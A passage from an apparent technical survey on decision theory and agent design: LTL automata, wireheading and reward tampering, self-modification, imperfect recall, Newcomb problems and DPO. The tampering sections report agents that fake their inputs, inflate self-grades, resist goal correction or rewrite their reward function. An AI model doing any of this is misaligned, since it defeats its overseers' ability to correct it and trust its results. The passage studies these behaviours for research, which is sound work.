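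In theory, this can take a very long time. For ten states, two actions and probabilities in tenths, the worst-case bound on the gap is about 10⁻⁵⁸, and the tolerance gets that small only at stage 193. But on nine standard benchmarks, the policies settled at a median of stage 2. On one of these benchmarks, the algorithm's upper and lower bounds on the probability of success began to converge only around stage 16, so they could confirm that the policy was optimal only long after the algorithm had found it.

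### The size of the automaton

Combining the environment with an automaton multiplies the number of states. For the goal and the pit it only doubles them, but in the worst case the smallest deterministic automaton for an LTL formula is doubly exponential in the formula's length. Suppose the robot passes parcels labelled with n-digit binary codes and later receives a request for one code, and the task is to have already passed that parcel. The formula compares the codes digit by digit, so its length grows modestly with n, but the automaton must distinguish every set of codes the robot may have passed. There are 2ⁿ codes and 2 to the power 2ⁿ sets, so five digits give 32 codes and more than four billion sets.

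The current set fits in 32 bits, and a program can update it as the robot moves without ever building the whole automaton. Learning is harder, because basic Q-learning has to learn about each combination of place and automaton state separately. The record of transitions in Le and colleagues' reward creates a similar problem, since ten combined states and two actions allow 200 different transitions, and so up to 2²⁰⁰ different records. If the designer knows which transitions are possible, even without knowing their probabilities, the reward doesn't need the record and takes no more memory than the automaton.

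A long LTL formula does not always require a large automaton. Yang and colleagues point out that "carry the parcel for 100 steps" takes 100 clauses in LTL, but an automaton for it only has to count to 100.

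## Reward and utility when the agent can alter its inputs or its own goal

An automaton that rewards the delivery robot for reaching the office needs some device to supply a record of what the robot has done. Suppose a scanner at the office reads the barcode on each parcel and sends the robot a reward. As long as the robot can trigger the scanner only by bringing parcels, "maximise the scanner's signal" and "maximise deliveries" rank all policies the same way. If the robot can also print barcodes, the two goals no longer rank all policies the same way, because the robot can trigger the scanner with less effort than a delivery takes.

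Let O(s) be what the scanner reports when the world is in state s, and let R turn reports into rewards. While O is fixed and its reports match the deliveries, the designer can choose R so that R(O(s)) equals the intended reward in every state. Once the robot's actions can change O, the same state can produce different rewards. If a false report is identical to a true one, any rule that uses only the latest report gives both the same reward.

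Researchers call it wireheading when an agent exploits this gap, after experiments in the 1950s in which rats neglected food to stimulate the pleasure centres of their brains. A more recent term, reward tampering, also covers changes to the reward function itself.

### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), gave an agent full control over its inputs by placing a "delusion box" between it and the world. At each step the agent chooses an ordinary action and a program for the box, and the world's next observation passes through that program before it reaches the agent. They asked which of four variants of AIXI would use the box.

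The reward-seeking agent's utility is the reward in its latest observation, so it programs the box to show the maximum reward of 1 at every step. It does not need to be certain that the box exists. Let p be the probability it assigns to the box existing, and r the average reward it expects if the box exists but goes unused. Using the box is worth at least p per step, and not using it is worth at most pr + (1 − p), so the agent uses the box once p exceeds 1/(2 − r), which is about 71% if r is 0.6.

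The goal-seeking agent gets a utility of 1 when its observations indicate that it has reached its goal, and each step of delay halves the value. If the real task takes ten steps but three false observations are enough, the agent uses the box when p exceeds 1/128. The prediction-seeking agent gets 1 whenever it predicts its next observation correctly, so it uses the box to produce a predictable sequence.

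The knowledge-seeking agent's goal is to rule out as many hypotheses about its environment as possible. Observations it has written itself give it no information about the world behind the box, so the optimal version does not consistently use the box. But this goal is very specialised and does not help a designer who wants parcels delivered.

The reward-seeking agent has to falsify only its reward, so it can still see everything else. This matters when the environment can also alter the agent's code. Ring and Orseau argue that, in a simple case, the best reward-seeking policy is then also the best policy for an agent that aims only to keep its code intact, because the delusion box provides full reward as long as the code survives. A wireheading agent might therefore defend itself, much as AIXI avoids death when its rewards are positive.

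### Utility computed on a model of the world

The agents that use the box all have utility functions that depend on what they observe. Hibbard (2012) proposed in *Model-based Utility Functions* that an agent should learn a model of the world from its actions and observations, then compute utility from the state of the world according to that model. If the robot prints a false barcode, its model includes both the barcode and the parcel still on its cart, so the trick adds no utility.

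In one of Hibbard's examples, a coin toss sets a switch to on or off every four steps. The agent scores 1 whenever its guess from the step before matches the switch. If it watches the switch, it guesses correctly on three steps out of four and has an even chance on the other, for an average of 0.875. If it uses a delusion box to overwrite its observations of the switch, its average falls to 0.5. The agent therefore does not use the box, because it needs accurate observations to score well.

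This argument requires that the agent must keep observing the world to predict it. In a deterministic world, an agent with an accurate model can predict everything without further observations, so it loses nothing by deluding itself. Hibbard acknowledges this exception and notes that two examples do not prove a result for a broad class of agents.

The designer must also describe the goal before the agent has learned its model. Hibbard's agent starts with a specification, such as "John Smith is healthy", and searches its learned model for a match. It may find none, or the wrong one. Until the robot prints its first barcode, "the parcel is in the office" and "the scanner has read a barcode" are always true together. A model that represents them as one fact predicts every observation up to that point correctly, but a utility function defined on that fact gives the robot the same reason to print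 barcodes as before.

### Three ways to value a change of goal

An agent that leaves its inputs alone might still change its goal. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, modelled an agent whose every action has two parts, something it does in the world and the utility function it will have at the next step. To compare actions, such an agent needs to settle which utility function scores the future and which policy will choose its later actions. They defined three value functions:

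| Value function | Utility function that scores the future | Policy assumed for later actions |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one the agent will have then | Present or future |
| Ignorant | The present one | Present |
| Realistic | The present one | Future |

If the agent cannot modify itself, its goals and policies stay the same, so the three value functions agree on every action. Tests in that setting cannot show which one an agent uses.

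Suppose the robot's present goal scores deliveries at 0.6 per step and the discount factor γ is 0.9. Delivering forever is then worth 0.6/(1 − 0.9) = 6. The robot can also adopt a new goal that scores every step 1, whatever the robot does. Adopting it is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 when measured by the new goal. Idling would then score as well as delivering, and we assume the robot would idle.

| | Deliver and keep the goal | Idle and switch | Deliver once and switch |
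|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| Ignorant | 6 | 5.4 | 6 |
| Realistic | 6 | 0 | 0.6 |

The hedonistic agent compares 10 with 6 and switches. The realistic agent predicts that the robot would be idle after the switch and judges that outcome by its present goal, so it compares 0 with 6 and refuses. Delivering one last parcel during the switch would raise the value of switching only to 0.6.

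The ignorant agent assumes that its current policy will keep choosing its actions whatever goal it adopts. It prefers not to switch goals if switching means idling for a step, but if it can deliver while it switches, it assigns a value of 6 to both switching and not switching. It may therefore switch by accident and get 0.6 instead of the 6 it expected.

Everitt, Filan and colleagues proved general versions of these results. For a hedonistic agent, adopting the goal that always scores 1 is optimal whatever its original goal. A realistic agent that starts with an optimal policy may modify itself, for example to run faster code with the same behaviour, but every policy it adopts will act optimally by its original goal in the situations that actually arise. This is because the agent gives every possible observation a positive probability, so a new policy that would act worse after some observation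 has a lower expected value than the old one, and an optimal agent would not adopt it.

Hibbard had already proved that an agent will not modify itself if it would make only changes that are strict improvements. But that result also holds for the ignorant agent, because the condition rules out changes to which the agent is indifferent. The later theorem does not require this condition.

#### What the realistic agent still gets wrong

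The theorem covers changes to the robot's goal but not to its inputs. If the realistic robot currently aims to maximise the scanner's signal, and false barcodes would give a signal of 1 at every step, it compares 10 with 6 and prints the barcodes without changing its utility function. Model-based utility and the realistic value function therefore solve different problems, and an agent may need both.

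A realistic agent also resists correction. If the clinic gave the robot the wrong goal and then tried to replace that goal, the robot would judge the replacement by the wrong goal and refuse it. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) gives a way to turn any goal that does not value its own preservation into one that accepts updates. Under a further condition, the best policy for the new goal acts as before, apart from accepting updates.

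The guarantee also depends on perfect optimisation. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, considered agents that may choose an action whose value is up to ε below the best. Discounting makes a distant loss look small, so such an agent may accept a modification that will cost much more than ε when the time comes. In the worst case, the loss after t steps grows in proportion to

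ε/γᵗ⁻¹,

until nothing is left to lose. With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, this expression reaches about 0.1 at step 23 and exceeds 10, the most the agent could ever obtain, at step 67. An agent that optimises perfectly but has slightly wrong beliefs, utilities or discounting loses no more than it would without self-modification. These are worst cases, and typical agents may do much better.

### Tracing the motive to tamper

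*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) separates tampering with the reward function from tampering with its inputs. It uses diagrams with arrows from each decision to whatever it directly affects, and from there to the rewards. An agent can have a motive to influence something only if a path of arrows runs from its decision through that thing to its reward, but such a path does not prove that the agent has that motive.

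Their main example is a small grid in which an agent should collect diamonds and leave rocks alone. Its reward function mistakenly rewards rocks, but a user corrects the mistake if the agent passes by. The agent can also step on special tiles to change which objects are rewarded. An agent that maximises the reward it will actually receive makes both objects rewarding and collects both.

An agent with the realistic value function avoids the user and the tiles, so it keeps the mistaken reward function and gathers rocks. The counterpart of the ignorant agent plans as if its present reward function would govern all its later actions. It has no motive to avoid the user or to step on the tiles, so it accepts the correction and gathers diamonds. This indifference makes the agent easy to correct, but it also exposed the robot to accidents. The better design depends on whether the designer is more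 worried about accidental changes or about having chosen the wrong reward function. Q-learning may be inherently correctable in this way.

These conclusions assume that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. If others can read the reward function, the agent may have a motive to change it, for example to convince them that the agent will cooperate.

Another design treats the intended reward as an unknown fact and the user's corrections as evidence about it. In the grid, this agent visits the user as soon as possible. But the designer has to specify how the evidence relates to the intended reward, and an agent that wants more evidence might interrogate the user by force.

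Everitt, Hutter and colleagues imagine an agent that tampers with its inputs by taping pictures of diamonds to its camera lens. A reward function that depends on the whole history can prevent this by giving reward only while the agent follows one particular policy that does the task. Like Shah's construction, this works in principle but requires the designer to know the policy already.

They also adopt Hibbard's idea by making rewards depend on the agent's beliefs, and identify a further risk that training may change how those beliefs are stored. Suppose the agent stores 90% confidence that a parcel has arrived as (0.9, 0.1), and further training reverses the order of the numbers. A reward function that still uses the old order will then reward the opposite outcome. The design also needs observations that sometimes reveal progress on the task, because otherwise the agent's beliefs contain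 nothing to reward. Combining belief-based rewards with the correctable design removes the motive for both kinds of tampering under their assumptions, but the designer still has to find a good reward function.

### Experiments with learning agents

The theorems describe optimal policies, but training may produce other policies. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2026) gave language models direct control over a reward. They trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to classify film reviews, do single-digit arithmetic and summarise news articles. In the "Selfgrade" condition, the model graded its own answer from 0 to 1 and received that grade as its reward. In the "Honest" condition, the model also graded itself, but an external score determined its reward. In the control condition, the model gave no grade.

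A model that can always award itself 1 earns more reward by doing so than by giving any honest grade below 1, whatever the discount factor. On summaries, Llama's reward in the Selfgrade condition rose to about 0.95, while its external score stayed near 0.05, compared with an external score of about 0.20 in the control group. Self-grades exceeded external scores by about 0.92 in the Selfgrade condition and 0.55 in the Honest condition, so more than half of the inflation was present even when inflating the grade earned nothing.

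The low scores are weak evidence of wireheading, because a reward that doesn't depend on the answer can't train a model to do the task. The difference in grade inflation between the two conditions is better evidence, and it is consistent with the theory. Mistral inflated its grades but still got 75% of the arithmetic right, so tampering did not always replace doing the task.

Language models may also exploit an observation channel without training on the task. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, tested models on text versions of simple grid games. In one game, where the agent can make dry tomatoes look watered, GPT-5-mini averaged 13.3 points on the visible score but 3.4 on the hidden score, which measures what the designer wanted. The prompts described neither the aim nor the reward, so the gap does not show that the model was trying to maximise a score.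 In another game, Qwen3-235B-Thinking got a high safety score for not resisting interruption, but only because it mistook the interruption tile for an object to collect.

The closest experiment to a change of goal is a 2024 study in which Carson Denison and colleagues trained language models on a series of tasks that were increasingly easy to game. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reports that the models sometimes went on to rewrite their own reward function, though in fewer than 1% of trials, and that further training did not eliminate the behaviour. The review questions whether this would happen under natural conditions. The experiment also does not test the three value functions, because it does not establish how the models valued the future under a new reward function or whether trained models pursue reward at all.

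#### When solving the task is still optimal

A perfect optimiser would also tamper in Africa and Ting's experiment, but it would still complete the task in the case Metoyer (2026) studied in *Satisfied, Not Solving*. An agent in a small maze has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. It also has three needs that grow over time, which it can relieve by seeing new views, picking up objects and opening doors. Its reward is homeostatic, meaning that the agent earns it by bringing its needs back down.

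Each of the agent's three needs starts at 0.5, and its "drive" is the sum of their squares, so drive starts at 0.75. The reward at each step is the fall in drive. As in potential shaping, the intermediate values cancel when the rewards are added up, so no policy can get more than 0.75 from relieving the agent's needs. Metoyer then added an action that resets all three needs to 0. On each of 200 sampled layouts, the best route found to the goal, with one or two resets on the way, had a discounted return of at least 1.46. An agent that only resets its needs therefore gets at most about half the return it could.

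Metoyer trained agents with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Without the reset action, 71 of 80 training runs solved the maze, but with it only 2 of 80 did. In a second maze the numbers were 20 of 20 and 0 of 20. The agents with the reset action chose among their seven actions almost at random, and in some settings they used the reset less often than chance, so they had not learned an efficient way to tamper.

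Metoyer's explanation, which the experiments did not test, is that almost random behaviour collects nearly all of the reward for relieving needs, and that these frequent rewards drown out the rare reward for reaching the goal. The results cover only two mazes and one algorithm, but they show that a learner can fail through tampering even when the best policy completes the task, which an analysis of motives alone would miss. A penalty of 0.01 for each reset raised the number of solved runs only from 1 to 3 out of 20, but a penalty of 0.1 raised it to all 20.

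## Choosing actions and choosing policies when the environment predicts the agent

A policy gives an action for every situation. In a Markov decision process, the standard model of reinforcement learning, it makes no difference whether an agent chooses its whole policy in advance or chooses each action when the time comes. The next state and reward depend only on the current state and action, and a policy that takes the best action in every state is the best policy overall.

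This equivalence depends on two assumptions. The environment must respond to the agent's actions, not to its policy. For example, the clinic's lift must not jam more often because the delivery robot's policy is to use it. The agent must also be able to tell its states apart. It can then change its action in one state without changing its behaviour in the others, so a policy that no single change can improve is optimal.

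If an agent lacks memory, its policy can pass this test and still be poor. Suppose a robot leaves a parcel in the left or right locker in the morning, loses its memory at noon and opens one locker in the afternoon. Finding the parcel on the left is worth 1, finding it on the right is worth 2, and opening an empty locker is worth 0. If the robot's policy is to use the left locker both times, changing either choice alone lowers the value to 0, but changing both raises it to 2.

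### The absent-minded driver

The best-known failure of the equivalence comes from *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997). A man is driving home from a bar. The first exit leads to a disastrous area (worth 0) and the second leads home (worth 4). If he takes neither, he ends up at a motel (worth 1). The exits look alike, and he cannot remember whether he has already passed one.

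If he always exits he gets 0, and if he never exits he gets 1. If he continues with probability p at each junction, he reaches the motel with probability p² and home with probability p(1 − p), so the policy is worth

p² + 4p(1 − p) = 4p − 3p².

The expected payoff is highest at p = 2/3, where it equals 4/3. Randomising is strictly better here than any fixed rule, which never happens in a Markov decision process. Piccione and Rubinstein show that it can happen only if the agent cannot tell apart two points on the same path, a condition they call absent-mindedness.

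Now suppose the driver reaches a junction and reconsiders. Under his plan he reaches the first junction on every trip and the second on two trips in three, so he believes with probability 3/5 that he is at the first. If he is, the rest of the trip is worth 4p − 3p². If he is at the second, it is worth p + 4(1 − p) = 4 − 3p. The average is

(3/5)(4p − 3p²) + (2/5)(4 − 3p),

which is 1.6 at p = 2/3 but 1.8 at p = 1/3. He therefore wants to exit more often than he planned, although he has learned nothing new and his preferences have not changed. If he follows the new rule at both junctions, his trips are worth only 1 on average.

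The calculation goes wrong because it changes the policy but keeps the beliefs based on the old one. When a driver who continues with probability 1/3 is at a junction, it is the second one a quarter of the time, not two fifths. If he keeps adjusting his beliefs and his policy to each other, the only policy he would not want to revise is to continue with probability 4/9, which is worth about 1.19, still less than 4/3.

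### Replies that restore agreement

Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997) argue in *The Absent-Minded Driver* that there is no inconsistency, because the driver controls only his action at the junction where he is and must take his behaviour at the other one as given. Suppose he expects to continue with probability 2/3 at the other junction. Exiting now is worth (3/5) × 0 + (2/5) × 4 = 1.6. Continuing from the first junction is worth (1/3) × 4 + (2/3) × 1 = 2, and continuing from the second is worth 1, so continuing now is worth (3/5) × 2 + (2/5) × 1 = 1.6. He is indifferent, so he has no reason to depart from his plan. Piccione and Rubinstein prove that the best policy always passes this test.

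In *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox*, Gilboa (1997) argued that a properly stated decision problem never groups two points on one path into the same situation. He replaced the driver with two agents, each equally likely to act first. In their only symmetric equilibrium, both agents follow the driver's best policy. But in another equilibrium, one agent always exits and the other always continues, which gives an average payoff of 2 that no absent-minded driver can achieve. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) surveyed the replies in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* and remained unconvinced that any one of them was the correct reading. They asked why a driver should believe that changing his action now is no evidence about what he will do in identical circumstances later.

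Causal and evidential decision theory differ on that question. Causal decision theory values an action by what it brings about, while evidential decision theory values it by what the agent should expect on learning that it takes that action. Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023), in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, describe how each theory needs its own way of forming beliefs. Aumann and his co-authors reason causally and use the belief of 3/5, which comes from counting every visit to a junction. An evidential driver assumes that any new rule applies at both junctions and counts each trip once, however many junctions it includes. The expected payoff is then 4p − 3p², as before, which is highest at p = 2/3.

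Mixing the two methods can lose money. In an example adapted from Piccione and Rubinstein, a forgetful agent wakes once if a coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails. At each waking, it can take a bet that pays $1.10 on heads and loses $1 on tails. An agent that counts each toss once gives heads a probability of ½. If it also treats each bet as an isolated choice, it accepts, expecting to gain 5 cents. But after tails it accepts twice and loses $2, so it loses 45 cents per toss on average. An agent that counts every waking gives heads a probability of ⅓ and refuses the bet. An agent that uses ½ also refuses if it recognises that accepting once means accepting every time.

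Even with the right beliefs, an agent can settle on a policy that is stable but not the best. Tewolde and colleagues restate the result that the best policy is always stable under evidential reasoning, and any policy stable under evidential reasoning is also stable under causal reasoning. Neither converse holds. Suppose a robot gets 5 if it turns left at one junction and right at the next, identical one, and 0 otherwise. If its policy is to go straight on, changing its action at just one junction gains nothing, so the policy is stable under causal reasoning. It is not stable under evidential reasoning, because turning left or right with equal probability at both junctions would be worth 5/4. In the two-locker example, a worse policy is stable under both kinds of reasoning, because the morning and afternoon are different situations and the robot would have to change its rule for both to do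 better.

The loss of equivalence also makes planning harder. An agent with perfect memory can find its best policy efficiently by working through its choices one at a time. Without perfect memory the problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case quickly. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces 61 test problems, some about AI systems that cannot tell a safety test from real use. A commercial solver that looks for the best policy failed on all but tiny problems. Faster methods found policies that are stable under causal reasoning, but these policies are not guaranteed to be the best.

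### Learning when rewards depend on the policy

The driver violates the assumption about memory, whereas Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969, violates the one about the environment. A transparent box contains $1,000, and an opaque box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and left it empty otherwise.

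*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) turned this into a learning problem with smaller payoffs. Let q be the probability that the agent's policy takes one box. The predictor knows the policy but not which action the agent will draw from it, and fills the opaque box with probability q. The opaque box is worth 10 when full, and the transparent box is worth 5.

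| | Expected reward |
|---|---|
| Taking one box | 10q |
| Taking both boxes | 10q + 5 |
| The policy as a whole | 5 + 5q |

Under any fixed policy, taking both boxes earns 5 more than taking one. But the best policy is to always take one box (q = 1), which earns 10, whereas always taking both earns 5. The best policy therefore never takes the action with the higher expected reward, so the Bellman optimality equation, on which Q-learning relies, does not hold here.

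Bell and colleagues studied learners that estimate the value of each action and increasingly choose the action with the highest estimate. They prove that if such a learner keeps exploring and its estimates become accurate, it can settle only on a ratifiable policy, meaning that every action it takes is best given that the agent has that policy. In Newcomb's problem, the only ratifiable policy is to take both boxes. A learner that starts at q = ½ receives average rewards of 5 for one box and 10 for both, so it shifts towards taking both, and its rewards fall as it shifts. The theorem that Q-learning finds the best policy in a Markov decision process therefore does not hold here. A learner that stops exploring might keep taking one box, but only because it no longer tries taking both.

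Some learners never settle on a policy. In another of the problems, Death predicts whether a man will stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and goes to the city it predicts. The best policy, and the only ratifiable one, is to choose each city half the time. A learner that usually takes the action that looks best and occasionally picks at random always favours one city strongly, so it cannot converge to this policy. Learners that vary their choices more smoothly reached the best policy in experiments on a similar problem, if they reduced their randomness slowly enough. But Bell and colleagues also constructed a problem with three actions in which such learners provably fail to converge.

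The same thing can happen with a self-driving car that chooses at random each day between careful and aggressive driving. Because other drivers do not know which it has chosen, careful driving may look clearly better. Once every car of that type drives carefully and people know it, other drivers may start cutting in front of these cars. The daily experiment misses this response because it measures the effect of a single day's action rather than the effect of a policy that other drivers know about.

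One remedy is to estimate the value of policies instead of actions. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) does this for small problems in which the state does not change, using an agent that judges each policy by the lowest expected value its hypotheses allow. However, there are usually far more policies than actions, and ordinary reinforcement learning is efficient because it does not have to search through the policies.

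Another remedy treats Newcomb's problem as a case of absent-mindedness. If the predictor works by simulating the agent, the agent cannot tell whether it is the real one or the simulation. In *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) show that a causal reasoner who assigns equal probability to each should take one box. This gains $1,000,000 if it is in the simulation and loses $1,000 if it is not, an average gain of $499,500. They extend this to predictors that do not simulate anyone. If the prediction varies smoothly with the policy, suitable beliefs always make the best policy acceptable to a causal reasoner. No reasonable beliefs do so in some problems where the prediction can jump, as when a predictor fills the box only for agents that are completely certain to take one.

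### Acts as functions and acts as propositions

Piccione and Rubinstein suggest that the driver's trouble may come from applying expected utility theory where its assumptions do not hold. In Leonard Savage's framework, an act is a function that assigns an outcome to each state of the world, and the probability of a state does not depend on the act. "Being at the second junction" is not such a state, because its probability depends on how the driver acts at the first.

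In Newcomb's problem, the recommended action depends on how the states are defined. If the states are "the opaque box is full" and "the opaque box is empty", taking both boxes gives 5 more in each state, so it is better whatever their probabilities. If the states are "the prediction is right" and "the prediction is wrong", with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, taking one box is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 and taking both is worth 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 15 = 6. A causal theorist rejects the second set of states because, once the box is full or empty, the agent's choice determines whether the prediction was right.

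The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a different framework in the 1960s, for which the mathematician Ethan Bolker supplied the axioms. Acts, states and outcomes are all propositions, such as "I take one box" or "the box is full", and the agent has a probability P and a value V for each, including propositions about its own acts. If A and B cannot both be true, then

V(A or B) = [P(A)V(A) + P(B)V(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)].

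The value of an act is thus the value the agent expects on learning that it performs the act. If the predictor is right 90% of the time, taking one box is again worth 9 and taking both is worth 6, but this calculation doesn't require finding states that are independent of the act.

The price is that preferences no longer determine the probabilities. Savage's theorem yields exactly one probability for each event, and a utility function unique up to positive affine transformation, as in the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem. In the Jeffrey–Bolker framework, set the value of a certainty to 0 and choose a number c. Then replace P and V by

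P′(A) = P(A)(1 + cV(A)) and V′(A) = V(A) / (1 + cV(A)).

If 1 + cV(A) is positive for every proposition A, P′ is also a probability and V′ ranks all propositions as V does. The product of probability and value is the same in both descriptions, so the formula for "A or B" still holds.

Suppose Ines, the clinic's manager, gives "the lift works tomorrow" a value of 1 and "the lift jams tomorrow" a value of −1, each with probability ½. With c = ½, the same preferences fit different beliefs:

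| | Probability of working | Probability of jamming | Value of working | Value of jamming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First description | ½ | ½ | 1 | −1 |
| Second description | ¾ | ¼ | ⅔ | −2 |

In Savage's framework, an observer could ask Ines whether she would rather win a prize if the lift works or the same prize if it jams. Indifference would show that she finds the two equally likely. This test requires prizes whose value is the same in every state, and acts that can attach them to any state. Jeffrey's agent ranks only propositions, so how Ines ranks "the lift jams and Ines wins the prize" also depends on how she values the jam. The evidence about her probabilities comes from how she ranks "A or B" relative to other propositions, and different probabilities can produce the same ranking if her values also differ.

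So inferring an agent's beliefs from its preferences may work in Savage's framework but fail in Jeffrey's. Comparisons of strength also fail, because a jam is as bad as a working lift is good in the first description but three times as bad in the second. The ambiguity disappears if values have neither an upper nor a lower limit, because then only c = 0 keeps every probability positive. It also disappears if the observer learns directly which propositions the agent finds more likely.

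### Agents that predict their own actions

AIXI, the theoretical agent that considers every computable environment, has beliefs about its environment but not about its own policy. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) replaces these environments with "universes", each of which generates both the agent's actions and its observations. The paper's embedded Bayesian agent updates its beliefs about universes after both its actions and its observations. It evaluates an action by what it should expect given that it takes that action, as Jeffrey's agent does.

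This can lead to cooperation in a Prisoner's Dilemma against a similar agent. Suppose mutual cooperation is worth 3 to each agent and mutual defection 2, and when only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator 0. If the agent believes that its opponent will make the same choice with probability 0.9, the expected value of cooperating is 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 0 = 2.7 and that of defecting is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 5 = 2.3, so it cooperates. It does so whenever that probability exceeds 5/6. A causal reasoner defects at any probability, because defecting gains 2 whatever the opponent does.

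Meulemans and colleagues chose to make the agent an evidential reasoner because this permits cooperation and because current AI models estimate the kind of conditional probabilities that evidential reasoning uses. The agent would have been a causal reasoner if it updated only on its observations. The belief in similarity has a more general basis, since a program that describes a universe with two similar agents can reuse part of its code, and a prior that favours short programs therefore favours such universes.

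An agent that conditions on its actions must give each of them a positive probability, because probabilities conditional on an event of probability 0 are undefined. A small probability is enough, but it can let far-fetched hypotheses determine the decision. Suppose an agent is 98% sure that it and its twin both always defect, and gives the remaining 2% to a universe where both act at random. Cooperating would be evidence for the random universe, where the twin cooperates only half the time, so its expected payoff is 1.5, compared with about 2 for defecting. Both twins therefore defect, and seeing this confirms their beliefs.

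This outcome is consistent with the paper's convergence theorem. If the agents' hypotheses include the true universe, the agents approach an equilibrium in which each acts optimally given its own beliefs. Those beliefs may be wrong about actions the agents do not take, and stronger conclusions need further conditions.

The agent also conditions on one action at a time rather than on its whole policy. Suppose both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent, and the predictor puts $1 million in the larger one only if it predicts that the agent, on seeing the million, would leave the $1,000 in the other box. Once the agent sees the million, its choice gives it no further evidence about whether the money is there, so it takes both boxes. A good predictor foresees this and leaves the larger box empty. The best policy is to take only the larger box, even after seeing the million. Meulemans and colleagues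 set aside the version of evidential decision theory that conditions on whole policies, which they found hard to formalise in their setting.

### Where the agent ends

Whether a problem counts as Newcomb-like also depends on what we call the agent. If the agent is a program that is already running, its rewards depend on its policy because a predictor has read its code. If the agent is a developer choosing which program to install, that choice is an ordinary action, with an expected reward of 5 + 5q in Bell and colleagues' version. The developer's best action is to install the best policy, so the equivalence holds again. Similarly, a driver with a notebook on the passenger seat is absent-minded only if we don't count the notebook as part of him.

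In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that whether a system is an agent at all depends on such choices. They adopt an account on which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal and adapts its behaviour to pursue it. They argue that judging each of these four properties requires a further commitment from the observer. For the boundary, they rely on a 2019 paper by Nan Jiang about a learning algorithm that contains a neural network. One could count the whole network and its random number generator as the agent, or only the last few layers. Jiang proved that quantities such as the optimal policy can differ between these descriptions, even though the machine is the same.

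The argument is philosophical, and Abel and colleagues leave a formal definition and proof to later work. They call the observer's commitments arbitrary, which goes further than Jiang's result. A boundary can be better or worse for a given purpose. Someone who wants to know what a deployed program will learn has to draw the boundary around the program, because the program's estimates change with experience. With the boundary there, Bell and colleagues' theorem predicts that the program will eventually take both boxes if it settles at all, even if its developer would have chosen a policy that takes one.

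## Training language models from human preferences through a reward model or directly

A language model is also a policy, since for each prompt x it gives every possible answer y a probability π(y|x). Developers can rarely write down a reward function for good answers, but people can say which of two answers they prefer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use these comparisons to train a reward model, a network that gives each answer a number, and then train the language model to produce answers with high rewards. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model.

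Rafailov and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, both routes lead to the same policy. In their experiments with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as RLHF. Later comparisons have often favoured RLHF, so at least one of the assumptions must fail in practice.

### Why both routes have the same optimum

The proof relies on a model of how people choose. In the Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952, a person prefers answer y₁ to answer y₂ with probability

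σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

If the rewards are equal, the person is equally likely to choose either answer. A gap of 1 gives the better answer a 73% chance, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. RLHF fits the reward model by choosing the rewards that make the observed comparisons most probable. It then looks for the policy that maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here π_ref is the reference policy, usually the language model before this training. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of log(π/π_ref) over answers from the new policy π. It is zero if the two policies are the same and grows as they diverge. The penalty keeps the model's answers close to the kind on which the reward model is accurate, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

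The derivation of DPO has four steps:

1. Let π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x), where Z(x) is the sum that makes the probabilities add up to 1. For each prompt, the objective equals β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*). The policy cannot affect the first term, and the KL divergence is zero only if π = π*, so π* is the unique optimum.
2. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives r(x, y) = β log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x).
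3. Z(x) is a sum over all possible answers, which is far too expensive to compute. But the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so β log Z(x) cancels.
4. The probability of each comparison now depends only on π* and π_ref. DPO puts the policy it is training in the place of π* and adjusts it to make the observed comparisons as probable as possible.

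For example, suppose the chat assistant at Ines's clinic has only two possible answers to a patient's question. The reference policy gives them probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8, their rewards are 1 and 0, and β = 0.5. The first answer has a weight of 0.2 × e² ≈ 1.478 and the second a weight of 0.8. Dividing each weight by their sum gives probabilities of 0.649 and 0.351.

We can also recover the reward gap from the policy. The first answer has an implicit reward of 0.5 × log(0.649/0.2) ≈ 0.588, and the second has 0.5 × log(0.351/0.8) ≈ −0.412. The gap is 1, the same as between the original rewards. Both implicit rewards are 0.412 below the originals because the formula leaves out β log Z(x).

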